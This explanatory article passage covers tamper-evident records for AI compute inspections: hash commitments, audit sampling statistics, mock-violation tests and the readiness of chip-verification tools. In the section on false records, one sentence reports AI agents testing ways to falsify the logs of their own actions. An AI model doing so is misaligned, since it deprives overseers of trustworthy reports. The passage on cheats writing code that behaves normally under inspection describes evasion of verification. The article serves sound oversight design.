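Everyone involved would post to a public ledger that allows additions but no changes:

| Who posts | What they post | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to each order, and the date its seal expires | That the order existed by then, and that the text released later is the original |
| Police or other agency | A commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof | That the request fits an order from a judge |
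| Company | A commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof | That the company supplied only what the order and the request covered |
| The courts together | Totals, such as the number of orders sent to each company | The scale of surveillance, provided the courts used true figures |

In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under this design, the forged orders would have had no matching commitment from a judge, so the prosecutor couldn't have posted a valid proof.

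The courts could calculate the totals without showing each other their figures. Each judge splits a number into random-looking pieces that add up to it. For instance, 7 might become 5,812, −9,340 and 3,535. Each piece goes to a different server, and the servers together work out the national total without seeing any judge's figure. Frankle and colleagues used twelve servers, one for each regional appeals court, because a direct calculation among hundreds of judges was too slow. In their tests, this version could handle the whole federal court system, with about 900 judges.

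Frankle and colleagues accept that no technology can make people record what really happened. If either the agency or the company posts a false entry, the other can report it. But if the two work together and post nothing, the ledger won't show it. They rely on judges to notice the missing entries when prosecutors bring the data to court as evidence. Even an unopened commitment can reveal too much. In a quiet district, news that a particular judge had approved some kind of surveillance might warn a gang.

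### A week of inspection records

Nobody has built such a system for AI inspections, so the numbers in this example are invented.

1. On Tuesday, two inspectors count 4,096 chips in a data centre. They enter the count, the seal numbers and some photographs on a tablet, which immediately computes a commitment to the record. They give the operator a copy of the commitment.
2. By Friday the authority has 1,024 records, numbered in order. A computer combines their commitments in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and after ten rounds has a single code.
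3. The authority publishes that code and sends it to every member government. Changing one digit in one record would change the code. The code doesn't reveal which sites the inspectors visited.
4. On Monday a public lottery draw decides which 60 records an auditor will open. The authority couldn't have known the numbers when its inspectors wrote the records.
5. The auditor, whom the independent appointments panel has chosen and cleared, reads the 60 records at the authority's offices. For each one, the authority supplies the random number and the ten other codes needed to recompute the published code. A different result would mean that someone had altered the record.

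Suppose 5 per cent of the records are false. Each one the auditor opens then has a 95 per cent chance of being true, and the chance that all 60 are true is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent. So the auditor will open at least one false record about 95 per cent of the time. The result depends heavily on how common false records are:

| Share of records that are false | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
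|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The number of records that must be opened hardly depends on the total, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. An authority with 10,000 records a week would still need to open only about 60 to have the same chance of finding a problem that affects 5 per cent of them.

Random sampling works well for detecting widespread carelessness or fraud, but a government hiding one data centre may need to falsify only one record. In a week with 1,024 records, a sample of 60 has about a 6 per cent chance of including that record. The auditor should therefore open a much larger share of the records from the biggest sites, where one false record could hide the most chips.

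### False or missing records

These percentages assume that the auditor can recognise a false record. A commitment shows that nobody has changed a record since the inspectors made it, but not that the record was true to begin with. If an operator bribed both inspectors to write 4,096 when they had counted 6,000 chips, the commitment would still be valid. A commitment to a falsified automatic log would be valid too, and some of the AI agents that METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI had tested ways of falsifying the record of their own actions.

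To recognise a false record, the auditor needs something to compare it with, such as the second inspector's separate notes, the building's electricity use or a return visit. If 5 per cent of the records are false and the auditor recognises only half of the false ones it checks, the chance of finding one falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If it recognises only a fifth, the chance falls to 45 per cent.

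Inspectors could also hide an embarrassing visit by making no record of it. Consecutive numbers would reveal a deleted record, but not a visit that was never recorded. To detect one, outsiders need evidence from another source, such as an operator's gate log or a satellite image of the inspectors' vehicles. Operators could also publish their own commitments to each visit, much as companies would in Frankle and colleagues' design. An operator working with a corrupt inspector would leave the visit out too, so evidence from someone unconnected with either would be stronger.

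Outsiders could use similar methods to check the authority's register against their own list of data centres. The authority would publish a commitment to the whole register and then prove that it contained, say, 108 of the 120 sites on their list, without revealing any other entries. It should give only the number of matches, and only to vetted groups. If anyone could ask about a single location, a spy could submit thousands of guesses and reconstruct the register. Comparing the totals for two lists that differ by one site would also reveal whether that site was registered, so the authority would have to limit repeated requests.

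Small totals can identify a country, much as specialists could probably have guessed which reprocessing plant the IAEA left unnamed in its report for 2000. Readers might also work out one country's figure by subtracting a total that excludes it from the total for all members. The authority could leave out figures below five or publish totals yearly instead of monthly. But that would hide cases in which it had let a single country refuse an inspection, which critics would need to see to detect unequal treatment. The auditor would have to examine those cases in confidence.

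### Mock violations

An audit of records can't show what inspectors fail to notice. Outsiders could measure this with blind tests, in which they arrange a harmless mock violation and see whether the inspectors catch it. With a government's permission, they might put unregistered chips in a warehouse or add a false entry to a data centre's log. Unlike the players in the Norwegian exercise, the inspectors wouldn't know it was a test.

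Suppose the inspectors catch all 60 violations of one kind. If their true miss rate were 5 per cent, they would have had only a 4.6 per cent chance of catching all 60. The organisers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate for this kind of test is below about 5 per cent. If the inspectors caught 58, the organisers could say only that the rate was below about 10 per cent.

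The result wouldn't apply to other kinds of violation. Inspectors who always notice a false serial number may still overlook a data centre in a converted aluminium smelter. Organisers could afford 60 tests with false paperwork, but hidden sites cost much more. At 2025 prices, equipping a site with 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million. Organisers could borrow or reuse chips, but might still manage only five such tests. Even if inspectors found all five sites, the true miss rate could be as high as 45 per cent.

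The organisers should publish a commitment to the details of each test before it starts, including the place, the date and what they have falsified. They couldn't then drop awkward results from the count without leaving a commitment unopened. A government caught with a real hidden data centre also couldn't claim it was a test, because no earlier commitment would describe it.

A mock violation could also cause a real crisis, since the draft treaty allows governments to use force against a country that is developing superintelligence. One official in Washington and one in Beijing could each hold a sealed description of the test and open it if somebody raised an alarm. Either official could warn the inspectors, but that risk is probably acceptable for a test involving a large hidden site.

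Publishing the results could help cheats. If inspectors had found 60 out of 60 warehouses but only two out of five smelters, the authority could publish the first result and hold back the second until it had fixed the weakness. But attentive readers might guess what the missing figure meant.

### How ready are these tools for AI?

An authority could start using commitments for inspectors' notes almost immediately, because the mathematics is well established and they take little computing power. Getting trustworthy readings from AI chips is much harder. Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of the methods they surveyed would need years of research.

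One such method would attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, which inspectors would compare with the work the operator had declared. An enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that researchers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That estimate may be optimistic, given how long Britain and Norway spent on a device that measured a single property of plutonium.

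Nvidia's chips already offer confidential computing, a feature that could let two governments run a program they had both approved on data that neither could read. This could help them test an AI model without copying it. But Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not be secure against a well-resourced government.

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues listed problems that researchers still had to solve before inspectors could check logged work by repeating it. An AI model may give slightly different results when it runs twice on the same input, so an honest operator could fail an exact comparison, while a looser comparison would make cheating easier. A cheat might also write code that behaves normally in the parts inspectors are likely to repeat. Somebody would also have to build small data centres that both sides trusted to repeat the work.

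Baker and colleagues based their paper on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and it had not yet been peer reviewed. They called for pilot projects and contests in which teams try to break the proposed systems. Many of the technologies didn't exist yet or had never faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors with enough physical access could often do without the missing technology. In that case, most of an authority's early records would be inspectors' notes of what they had counted and seen, and an auditor could start opening samples of them in the first week.
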